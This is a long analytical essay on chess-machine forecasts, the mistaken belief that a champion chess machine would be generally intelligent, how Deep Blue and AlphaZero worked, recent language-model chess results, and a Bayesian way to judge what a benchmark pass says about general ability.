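The three forecasting methods in the table were not clearly more accurate than a typical informed guess. Levy's trend line was 3 years early, the Deep Thought team's speed calculation was 5 years early, and the survey median was 3 years late. Individual opinions run from 30 years early to "never", but the methods all date from 1986 to 1990 and should be compared with opinions from those years. Berliner, Hsu, Kaufman, Hyatt and Adams all made guesses in that period that were also within five years of 1997. The methods did avoid extreme answers such as Levy's 2014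 and Cahlander's "never".

Levy's two forecasts are a better comparison because he made both, three years apart. His forecast from the trend was much more accurate than his forecast from judgement if the event was the match, but less accurate if the event was in 2006. One pair of forecasts can't establish a general rule.

The record is even weaker evidence of who is a good forecaster. Hsieh's date was only a year off, but he was wrong about how it would happen. He was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Blue, and expected something like Mephisto, a commercial program, on better hardware. Kurzweil's chess prediction came true by his deadline, but Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded his forecasts across many subjects and put his accuracy at 7%.

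Experts' forecasts don't differ much from other people's either. Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions of human-level AI contradicted each other and looked just like those of non-experts. In chess, the five named answers from Edmonton range from 1994 to 2014, plus a "never", and the seven from the newsgroup range from 1994 to 2020, plus a "never". Hyatt is in both groups, and the newsgroup had four more years of evidence.

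Judging a forecaster takes forecasts of many separate events, because a single chess forecast gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Open Philanthropy describes a list of 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and Richard Albright later assessed. If half of 100 independent forecasts come true, the standard error on the success rate is 5 percentage points.

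## The belief that a chess champion machine would be intelligent

The dates were only part of what people predicted. Many also expected that a machine able to beat the world champion would be intelligent in some broader way. This is harder to mark right or wrong, because people were making at least three different claims:

1. Championship chess takes general ability, which means competence across many unlike tasks without being rebuilt for each. A machine that beat the champion would therefore be good at much else.
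2. Working out how to build such a machine would teach people how intelligence works, even if the machine could do nothing but play chess.
3. Chess is a convenient test bed for techniques that people could later use on more important problems.

Someone can hold any one of these claims without the others. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win contradicts the claim about general ability. The match result doesn't settle whether building the machine taught anyone about intelligence or produced useful techniques.

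### What the early writers claimed

At the end of his paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Turing (1950) hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He wrote that many people would start with a very abstract activity, like chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. Turing said he didn't know which was right and thought people should try both. The passage doesn't imply that a machine that mastered chess would also understand English.

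Shannon published two articles on chess machines in 1950, and in both he treated chess as a test bed. In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, Shannon (1950) told readers of Scientific American that the problem was "of no importance in itself" and that the purpose was to develop techniques for practical uses. In the other article, a technical paper, he hoped that a solution would act as a "wedge" for opening up other problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones for routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody.

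Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis on the legacy of the Deep Blue match, writes that Shannon believed a good chess machine would shed light on human intelligence. But the sentence she quotes in support, the one about the wedge, concerns other problems for machines, not the human mind.

Shannon also did not endorse the belief that chess requires "thinking", writing only that it "is generally considered" to. He listed flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn as human advantages that his machine would lack, but still expected it to play a fairly strong game, so he can't have thought that such play depends on them. He made no claim about beating a champion.

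Newell, Shaw and Simon went further in their 1958 paper on chess programs. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In other words, a chess machine would explain intelligence. This view fit their own work, since their program was partly a model of how people think.

They allowed for an exception if somebody found a trick that was to human chess what the wheel is to the leg, a device that worked very well by quite different means. Such a machine might play excellent chess without adding to anyone's understanding of human thought. They didn't see one coming, but this is a fair description of the chess machine IBM later built.

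Even a machine that played in a human way might not have explained much. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. If a champion machine had learned chess from experience, its builders might not have been able to explain how it played.

Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who helped inspire the chess program Kaissa, gave the test-bed idea its best-known form in 1965, when he called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists have bred Drosophila, the fruit fly, in laboratories for over a century. Elephants are more useful, as McCarthy pointed out in 1989, but fruit flies are easier to study because a generation takes two weeks and a bottle holds a thousand of them. The magazine article *Computer Chess: The Drosophila of AI* credits the comparison to Simon and later McCarthy, but McCarthy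 always credited Kronrod.

Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly implies nothing about what a champion program would be like. Geneticists breed fruit flies to study heredity, and they don't expect even a remarkable fly to behave like another animal.

McCarthy gave two reasons for experimenting on chess. Researchers can compare a program with people at every level of skill, and chess positions pose a variety of problems "requiring a variety of intellectual mechanisms". The comparison with people worked as he described. Whether chess requires a variety of mechanisms depends on how much computing power is available, because with enough of it a program can play very well using mostly one mechanism.

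### Hofstadter, Kasparov and the machine that writes plays

The best argument for the claim about general ability came from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He ended a chapter with ten questions about AI and speculative answers, which he warned might change. To the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, he answered no. He thought there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but they would be generally intelligent rather than only chess players, and as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

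Hofstadter argued that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means seeing an activity from outside while doing it. For example, a person who has repeated the same three moves for an hour notices the repetition and wonders whether to stop. He thought that a program that could do this anywhere near as well as people can could no longer be confined to the task its programmers had in mind.

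The argument therefore has three premises: beating everyone at chess requires real intelligence, real intelligence requires the ability to step outside the system, and nobody can restrict a program with that ability to one subject. If all three are true, no program that only plays chess will ever beat everyone. By 2006 at the latest, such programs could beat the best players in the world, so at least one premise is false. The obvious candidate is the first, and Hofstadter could still be right about the other two.

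Kasparov made much the same connection in 1989, after he beat Deep Thought. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer that can beat the world champion can also read the best books in the world, "can write the best plays", and knows everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he added. She notes that ten years after he lost to Deep Blue, no computer could do any of those other things.

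Hofstadter and Kasparov agreed that a machine champion would need broad abilities. Hofstadter thought people might build such a machine, and he expected it to be an interesting conversationalist. Kasparov expected to stay unbeaten because he thought nobody could build one. An optimist could use the same assumption to argue that a machine champion was coming soon and that machine playwrights would come with it. People argued about when a machine would become champion, but hardly anyone checked whether it would need broad abilities.

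### Where the inference fails

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People need imagination, judgement and long-term planning to play chess at championship level.
2. Therefore championship chess requires imagination, judgement and long-term planning.
3. Therefore a machine that plays championship chess has these faculties.
4. These faculties are general, so the machine can use them for other things, such as writing plays.

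The mistake is in going from line 1 to line 2. Line 1 is about how humans play chess well, with brains that can consciously consider perhaps a few dozen positions before each move, while line 2 is about the game itself. Line 2 follows only if there is no other way to play that well.

That extra assumption was defensible in 1979. The best program had recently lost a match to Levy, who was well short of grandmaster strength, and calculations like Pachman's made exhaustive search seem hopeless. But the assumption was about algorithms and the speed of future computers, so reflecting on how champions think could not have supported it.

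The evidence from human champions was also weaker than it looked. Every champion had imagination and could hold a conversation about poetry, but the same was true of many people who were bad at chess. Until there were strong programs, every great player had a whole human mind, so the record of past champions couldn't show which parts of the mind great chess depended on.

Line 4 is doubtful too, even for people. De Groot and later researchers found that strong players are very good at remembering positions. Max Euwe, a former world champion, could reproduce a position with perhaps 25 pieces after seeing it for five to ten seconds, while players with lower ratings made more mistakes. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, everyone did badly, so the champion's advantage came from his knowledge of chess positions rather than a better memory.

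Hoekenga describes a similar finding by the psychologist Neil Charness, who followed one player's rise over nine years from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. At the end the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start, but he knew far more about chess. One player is a very small sample, but the result fits de Groot's comparison of experts with grandmasters. If chess skill is this specialised in people, there was little reason to expect a machine's skill to be general.

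### Doubts before the rematch

Shannon had pointed to the gap in the argument in 1950, before any chess program existed, by suggesting in effect that a machine might play differently from people. He advised programmers to match the machine's strategy to the computer, which is fast and accurate but bad at analysis and recognition, rather than design it "in our own image". He therefore expected the machine to rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do.

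By the early 1990s, brute-force programs were strong enough to show what a champion would probably look like. *Computer Chess: The Drosophila of AI*, written before Deep Blue had played Kasparov, forecast a machine champion within a few years but said this would mean "Sadly, not much" for other areas of AI. The same methods might help with checkers or Go, but they would not scale to fields such as robotics. The article compares the likely reaction to a machine champion with the complaints after the moon landings, when people asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't house the homeless.

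DeCoste, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expressed similar doubts in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, written between the two Kasparov matches. He thought the success of brute force raised the question of whether chess was complex enough to need general AI techniques at all. He also had "considerable doubts" that brute force would be enough to beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue won within a few months. He was right about what a win would mean but wrong about whether it would happen, which suggests that someone can be good at one of these judgments without being good at the other.

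DeCoste also gives one of the few concrete examples of chess working as a test bed. Some chess programs give each position a high and a low estimate instead of a single score, and stop searching once the low estimate for one move is above the high estimates for all the others. This gave him the idea for a method that learns high and low limits for each spacecraft sensor, so that a computer can raise an alarm when a reading falls outside them. He hoped to bring the method back to chess but had no convincing results there yet. The example shows that ideas from chess were applied to unrelated problems, although this one came from work on selective search, not from the brute-force approach that won the match.

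### What people concluded in 1996 and 1997

Hofstadter changed his mind after Deep Blue won a single game in February 1996. "I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He concluded that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings, but not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

Hofstadter promptly corrected the right part of his argument, but he then applied the old argument to music and literature. He said that chess was cerebral but lacked the emotional depth of these arts, which need a soul, and that it would be terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level. In 1979 he had compared chess with those same arts as a creative pursuit without an upper limit. He had narrowed his idea of thinking, which was one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen. He still seems to have assumed that if a task was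 hard enough, a machine would need the same faculties that humans use to do it.

After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an article for the New York Times three days after Kasparov's defeat, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake and asked what followed from it. He thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

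But McDermott rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue couldn't be intelligent because it only searched blindly through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that, like single neurons, aren't intelligent themselves. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others from memory. The grandmaster isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right idea "just occurs" to him and people call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, anyone could read the list, and the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's search. People who say grandmasters don't search like a computer usually know only that grandmasters aren't aware of doing it. McDermott agreed that they probably don't search that way, but he thought introspection was a terrible way to find out.

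He concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent, and argued that denying it thinks about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought of thinking as like flapping, one method of getting a result that a machine can get in another way, while McDermott treated it as more like flying, where any method that gets the result counts. They didn't disagree about anything Deep Blue had done, so no further match could have settled their dispute. Both agreed that Deep Blue was narrow, which is what matters for the claim about general ability.

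On television the day after the match, Hubert Dreyfus said that it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent like people. Ten years later, he told Hoekenga that calling it a step in that direction was like saying that an ape climbing a tree was making progress towards the moon. He had a good point about brute force in a game with formal rules. But in 1965 he had used the weakness of chess programs as his main example of what digital computers couldn't do. By the same reasoning, strong play should have been at least a little evidence in favour of AI.

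The philosopher John Searle said that Deep Blue had never played chess, because it didn't know that a knight was a knight. He considered it a tool that people used to play chess, much as they might use an abacus to do sums. On that view, no chess result could have shown whether machines think, so the match gave him no reason to change his mind.

At the other extreme, the columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape straightening its back and making its first arrow. In Turing's test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Krauthammer was among those who suggested that Deep Blue had passed a version of it, since Kasparov had suspected that a person was choosing some of the moves. But Turing's test is hard because the questioner may ask about anything, and Kasparov could probe Deep Blue only by playing chess.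 A single surprising bishop move that could have come from a person meets a very small part of what the test demands.

IBM said publicly that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, because it didn't simulate human thought. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, objected in a paper written just before the rematch. He thought AI should include any technique that lets a machine do intelligent tasks, however unlike human thinking it is. Otherwise, techniques would stop counting as AI once they worked, and the field would be left with its failures. This had already happened to software that reads printed text, which began as an AI problem but was no longer called AI once it came free with scanners. By 2007 Korf was less worried and thought AI was splitting into separate fields, as natural philosophy had.

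DeCoste's defence was narrower and, I think, easier to test. He left aside whether Deep Blue could think and valued the matches because they measured how far largely brute-force search could go in a hard domain. Researchers would then have to justify cleverer methods by showing that they did better.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy had expected since 1989 that special hardware might beat the champion, so the result did not shock him, but he was bothered by how little the field had learned. In *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science* in June 1997, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

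McCarthy named three things that people do when they play chess and that programs need for harder problems. People ignore most moves. They notice that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one, and don't reconsider it unless something has changed. They also divide the board into areas, such as the king's side and the queen's side, think about each separately, and then work out how they affect each other. Early programs did the first two. Programmers dropped them because faster computers made them unnecessary and sometimes, McCarthy admitted, because the programs played better without them.

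To show what the programs lacked, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as before because they would divide the board into parts, but programs wouldn't be able to search deeply. A rough calculation suggests that programs would search less deeply, but that the drop would be smaller than he implied. If the wide board had four times as many legal moves, about 140, perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave about 12 branches per ply instead of 6. A computer that could search 14 ply on an ordinary board would reach only about 10 on the wide one.

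McCarthy blamed the incentives. In 1989 he had written that the tournament calendar encouraged programmers to look only one to three years ahead, and that neither sport nor commerce mainly produces scientific papers. Funders were also part of the problem. He once persuaded a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that a student's work on chess combinations was a good way to study pattern recognition. The manager agreed, but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

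DeCoste had hoped that once a computer won a match, its makers would have less to hide and "the real science will begin in earnest". He wanted Deep Blue to play hundreds or thousands of games that anyone could study, but IBM retired it.

McCarthy's remedy was to limit the computing power. He suggested tournaments on identical machines with one second per move, and contests won by the program that solved difficult positions after examining the fewest positions. These limits would have made chess a better test bed. They might also have allowed a better test of the claim that a chess machine would explain intelligence, because a program that can examine only a few positions has to choose them well, as people do.

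In 1989 he wrote confidently that search could be made more efficient by "factors of thousands and even millions". The test of the slowed-down Stockfish 8 showed that he was right about the size of the savings, but Stockfish's programmers found them while trying to win games.

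## How Deep Blue worked and what else its methods could do

Deep Blue combined chips that could only play chess with a supercomputer that could run almost any program. IBM said the project would help with problems outside chess. Tracing one move through the 1997 machine shows what each part did, which helps in judging that claim. Most of the details come from a paper by the machine's designers, Campbell and colleagues.

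### One move through the machine

After Kasparov moved, Deep Blue first checked its opening book, a list of about 4,000 positions for which grandmasters had prepared a reply. If the position was in the book, the machine played the reply without searching. If not, it could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. Moves that had worked well for strong players got a small bonus, so Deep Blue preferred them unless its search found something better.

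The search ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 processors connected by a fast network. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that each processor controlled up to 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other 29. Those processors searched a few plies further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. Each chip searched the last four or five plies and sent back a score.

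The chips searched nearly all the positions. They handled the last four or five plies of a 12-ply search, and at about six branches per ply, those plies multiply the number of positions by 1,300 to 7,800. The processors therefore handled fewer than one position in a thousand. But their software controlled the first seven or eight plies, and the team could rewrite that software between games, though not the chips' circuits.

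The software also made the search more selective than the term "brute force" suggests. It examined every legal move to a set depth, then looked further along lines where one side had little choice. For example, if one reply was much better than all the others, the software treated it as forced and searched it more deeply, a technique called singular extension. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead, but it could follow a forcing line for twenty or more. This reduced the horizon effect, since stopping at a fixed depth does the most damage in forced sequences.

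At the end of each line, a chip scored the position with an evaluation function that had about 8,000 features. Many of these applied only to special kinds of position, which was one way to address Hyatt's complaint that programs applied good rules in the wrong circumstances. Before each search, the software adjusted the values of some features to suit the position on the board and loaded them into the chips. Deep Blue could also look up results in tables that covered every ending with five pieces or fewer, counting the kings, and some with six.

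People usually give Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions per second. It came close to that in quiet positions but reached only about half that speed in tactical ones, so its average in longer searches was 126 million. Each chip could examine at least 2 million positions per second, so the 480 chips together could in principle have examined nearly a billion. Most of that capacity went unused because chips had to wait for new positions to search.

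The designers couldn't say much about why the machine chose a particular move. Horgan interviewed them three weeks after the 1996 match for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Murray Campbell said that explaining a move was hard because it came from a search of about 20 billion positions, and Feng-hsiung Hsu added that they could see only one line of that search. Hsu also said the same machine could behave differently in the same position because a parallel search is partly random.

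### What could be used elsewhere

| Part of Deep Blue | Possible use outside chess |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 30 processors | Almost any large computing job |
| Method of dividing a search among processors | Other games and search problems, with new software |
| Rules for extending forced lines | Other two-player games |
| Chess chips | None |
| Evaluation features and their values | None |
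| Opening book and game database | None |
| Endgame tables | None for the tables, but the way of building them works for other games |

Deep Blue's evaluation function held most of its chess knowledge. Experts' changes had sometimes made Deep Thought play worse, so at a 1991 panel recorded by Levinson and colleagues, Hsu argued for an almost "knowledge-free" machine that would get its weights from good games. Deep Blue never went that far, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped adjust its evaluation before the 1997 match. Hsu still considered expert advice generally useful, and his example was a single machine. But his remedy applies more widely than anything in the evaluation function itself, because people can estimate weights in any field that has enough data.

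Marcy Holle, an IBM public relations manager, made a bigger claim to Horgan: "Chess is the perfect model for taking parallel processing and understanding it." She said IBM would take it to various applications, but nobody in the interview named an application that chess had improved. IBM's later account of Deep Blue mentions financial modelling, data mining and drug research, but only in general terms.

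An SP supercomputer could do such work without anything from the chess project. According to Hsu, at least one SP had over 4,000 processors by 1999, more than a hundred times as many as Deep Blue. In 1997, Deep Blue ranked only 259th among the world's supercomputers on a standard benchmark that tests solving large systems of equations, where chess chips are no help. The team probably learned things about parallel programming and chip design that were useful to IBM later. To show that this mattered much, IBM would need to identify a program outside chess that ran better because of what the team had learned.

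There is better evidence that earlier chess research helped other parts of computer science. At the 1991 panel, six years before Deep Blue won, Jonathan Schaeffer's main example was iterative deepening, in which a program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses each result to decide which moves to examine first in the next search. He said this was useful in other search problems too. David Wilkins, an AI researcher at SRI International, added the technique of working out and storing the result of every position in endings with few pieces. Tony Marsland thought AI could also learn from chess tournaments, and suggested similar contests for theorem provers and for translation programs. Schaeffer still wasn't sure that the results had justified the effort.

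### AlphaZero: one method, three players

Wilkins also proposed a tournament in which programs would receive the rules of a new game only at the start of the match. Deep Blue couldn't have entered, because the circuits that generated moves on each of its chips were laid out as a chessboard and couldn't handle different pieces or a larger board.

The program AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, came much closer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, without an opening book, endgame tables or evaluation features written by experts.

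AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large formula whose numbers are set by training. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to examine and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. At first the numbers are random, and so is the play. AlphaZero then plays games against itself, and training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves the search ranked highest. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

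After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. The short time is a little misleading, since 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were playing the practice games. After the full training run, AlphaZero played each opponent 100 times:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
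| Go | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess score of 64 out of 100 implies a lead of about 100 rating points. That margin is uncertain, because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't spend longer on hard moves. But the exact margin matters little to whether the learning method was general, because the same method had produced a player roughly as strong as the best, or stronger, in all three games.

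AlphaZero also searched selectively, examining 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare this with the selective approach that Shannon proposed in 1950. Simon and Newell had been right that a program could play superbly by choosing which positions to examine. But AlphaZero made those choices using millions of parameters set by training, and no computer in 1957 was powerful enough for that.

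The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaZero was the first program to show that it is possible to be "general and strong". Only the learning method was general, not the players it produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy, like Deep Blue, could play only chess.

People still had to program the rules and decide how to represent each game's board and moves. The experiments covered three board games, all with exact rules and no hidden information, though the paper's summary refers to "many challenging domains". A program can play such games against itself any number of times, which isn't possible with most of what people do. Still, this was a much clearer case of transfer than anything from Deep Blue, since DeepMind had originally devised the method for Go.

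### Language models that were bad at chess

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to continue text, and further training teaches them to follow instructions and solve problems. By 2025 most of them could hardly finish a game of chess, but they could write essays, translate, program and discuss poetry, which is roughly the range of abilities that Hofstadter and Kasparov had expected of a chess champion.

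*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for a picture of the board and a list of legal moves. Those without special training in step-by-step reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games. They were rarely checkmated, but they forfeited 72% of the games by failing to give a valid instruction. Most of the rest were draws, often because the models couldn't checkmate their opponent. Reasoning models won an average of 45% of their games. One of the best, OpenAI's o3 on its low-effort setting, then played a chess program at several levels and earned a rating of 758, which is beginner level.

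Other tests from that year had similar results. In *ChessArena* (2025), Maia-1100, a small program built to play like an amateur, ranked above every language model. o3 came second and picked good moves, but when it wasn't given a list of legal moves, about half its answers were in a format the test couldn't read. Some of the weakness was therefore a failure to follow the test's instructions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids most of this problem by asking for a single move in each of 100 new positions. When it came out in December 2025, no leading model had solved as many as 40% of them. Five people, mostly rated between 1700 and 2400, solved 40% to 75% of a slightly harder sample, though each tried only about 20 puzzles.

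The models improved quickly in 2026. *Game Arena* (2026) tested ten models current in February and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of o3. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3 Pro's successor at 1869 on another leaderboard in April. The latest figures are from October, when *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduced Queen, a specialised model that reached 2697. That was over 450 points above a Gemini model and over 600 above Sol, another general model, which puts those two at around 2200 and 2100.

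| Test | Model | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 | o3 (low effort) | 758 | Chess.com |
| *Game Arena*, models of February 2026 | o3 | 1009 | its own |
| *Game Arena*, models of February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | its own |
| Doroshenko, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | its own |
| *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, October 2026 | Sol | about 2100 | Lichess |
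| *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, October 2026 | Gemini | about 2200 | Lichess |

These ratings don't form a single trend line, because the scales and the rules of the tests differ. Each model in the October test also played only 32 games, so its rating is uncertain by at least 120 points either way. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on another chess model, tested Queen over 200 games against Stockfish and got 2354, which is 343 points lower. If the same difference applied to Gemini and Sol, their ratings would be roughly 1750 to 1900. On either scale, the best general models now play like good club players or a bit better, so the claim that they can't play chess is out of date. They are still far below the world champion and more than a thousand points below the best chess programs.

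Deep Blue and AlphaZero show that a machine can play championship chess without being able to do anything else. General ability doesn't guarantee good chess either, since the language models of 2025 had a wide range of abilities but still played like beginners. The two are related, though, because the models with better reasoning also played better chess, and the general models improved at both in 2026.

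General progress didn't always improve the models' chess, however. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model much less capable overall than o3. The paper also reports training a version of Llama, Meta's language model, on chess and estimates that version's strength at 2630. The basic design of language models can therefore support very strong chess, and most general models probably lacked the right training.

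Training on chess can also produce a narrow skill. *CHSM8* reports that C1-4B, a language model trained on chess problems, drew 12 and won none of 1,000 games against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. The model had learned to solve problems, but this skill didn't carry over to whole games.

Queen plays at about grandmaster level and explains its moves in English, but it gets its chess strength from a network taken from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that this network alone is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The Princeton researchers taught a language model to put a chess program's judgement into words, which is useful but doesn't make the language model a good player.

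A general model can also produce strong chess by writing a chess program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess programs that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best reached a rating of about 2100, and two beat a solid human-written program rated 1820. The top chess programs are rated above 3500, but the people running the agents didn't aim for grandmaster strength and stopped when progress seemed to stall. The agents could draw on decades of published work by chess programmers, so their success doesn't show that they could have invented the methods.

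People can also build machines that are far better at chess than they are. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told Horgan that it didn't take Deep Blue to beat him: "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me."

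## Judging whether a milestone is evidence of general ability

A chess win on its own is now very weak evidence that a machine has general ability, but someone in 1957 could reasonably have thought it would be strong evidence. The difference comes mostly from the estimated chance that a machine built only for chess could win.

### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. In odds form, it is

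odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general machine passes / chance that a narrow machine passes)

where a narrow machine is one that people built for that test alone. The numbers below are invented. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain machine has general ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. A general machine would have a 90% chance of beating the chess champion, and a narrow machine would have a 1% chance. A win then multiplies the odds by 90, from 1/9 to 10, so the probability of general ability rises from 10% to 91%.

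Now suppose full-width search on fast hardware gives a narrow machine a 90% chance of winning as well. A win then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 10%.

| Chance a general machine passes | Chance a narrow machine passes | Probability of general ability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
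| 20% | 90% | 2% | 47% |

Today, a general model would probably lose to the chess champion and a chess program would nearly always win, so beating the champion mainly suggests that a machine is a chess program.

Anyone who had read how Deep Blue worked already knew that it only played chess, so they didn't need this calculation. The calculation is more useful to forecasters, who have to decide what a success would mean before the machine exists, and to people judging a system whose workings they can't inspect.

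Even the 1% test becomes weak evidence if enough narrow machines take it. If one general machine and 100 narrow ones take it, the expected number of passes is 0.9 for the general machine and 1 for the narrow ones combined, so a machine that passes is slightly more likely to be narrow. News reports about the first machine to do something usually leave out how many others tried.

### Skill and intelligence

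The 1% figure seemed natural because it works for people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that could have gone into learning many other things. Chollet calls what is learned "skill" and reserves "intelligence" for how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills.

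Developers can make a machine skilled at a task without giving it general ability, either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet's example of the latter is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

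Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table. A program stores a vast number of game situations with a good action for each, finds the stored situation most like the current one, and copies the action. With unlimited examples, the program could play any video game well without getting better at anything else.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports Chollet's definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. This doubt is reasonable, because a system that had learned medicine, law and programming inefficiently would have general ability but do badly on Chollet's measure. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree, so dividing machines into two kinds in the odds calculation is a simplification.

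### Five questions to ask

The odds depend on the chances of passing, and five questions help in estimating them:

1. What is the cheapest narrow route to a pass?
2. Did people build the system for this test?
3. Does the same system do unlike tasks?
4. What help did it get?
5. Did anyone state beforehand what a pass would mean?

Chollet's own test, ARC, is a good one to try them on. In its visual puzzles, the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games with no instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading system tested scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under one set of conditions.

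The best way to find out whether a cheap, narrow program can reach a milestone is to look for one. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network, trained from scratch, that solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Scores at those levels are therefore weak evidence of broad ability. Neither program comes near 100%, but that doesn't rule out a narrow program that could, since no narrow program could beat the world chess champion in 1979 and one later did.

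Developers were already building programs for particular tests in the 1960s, when a researcher named Evans wrote one that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that the developer of such a program solves the problem in general form and the program only stores the solution, so he wants the tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on puzzles that are at least partly secret, for much the same reason.

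Keeping a test's puzzles secret doesn't stop people from building systems for its format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 and 75.56 in the two ARC contests of 2026. It runs on a general language model, so it is much less narrow than Deep Blue. But it uses a different procedure for each contest, and Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices. The scores are weaker evidence about the language model than they would be if it had achieved them without that work.

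Passing several different kinds of test is stronger evidence of general ability than passing one, because each pass multiplies the odds. In the second row of the table, a pass multiplies them by 3. If three machines each pass one such test, each has a 25% probability of general ability. If one machine passes all three, its odds are multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and its probability is 75%. This assumes that a narrow machine's results on the three tests are independent. They wouldn't be if the tests were sets of similar puzzles, because one trick might work on all of them.

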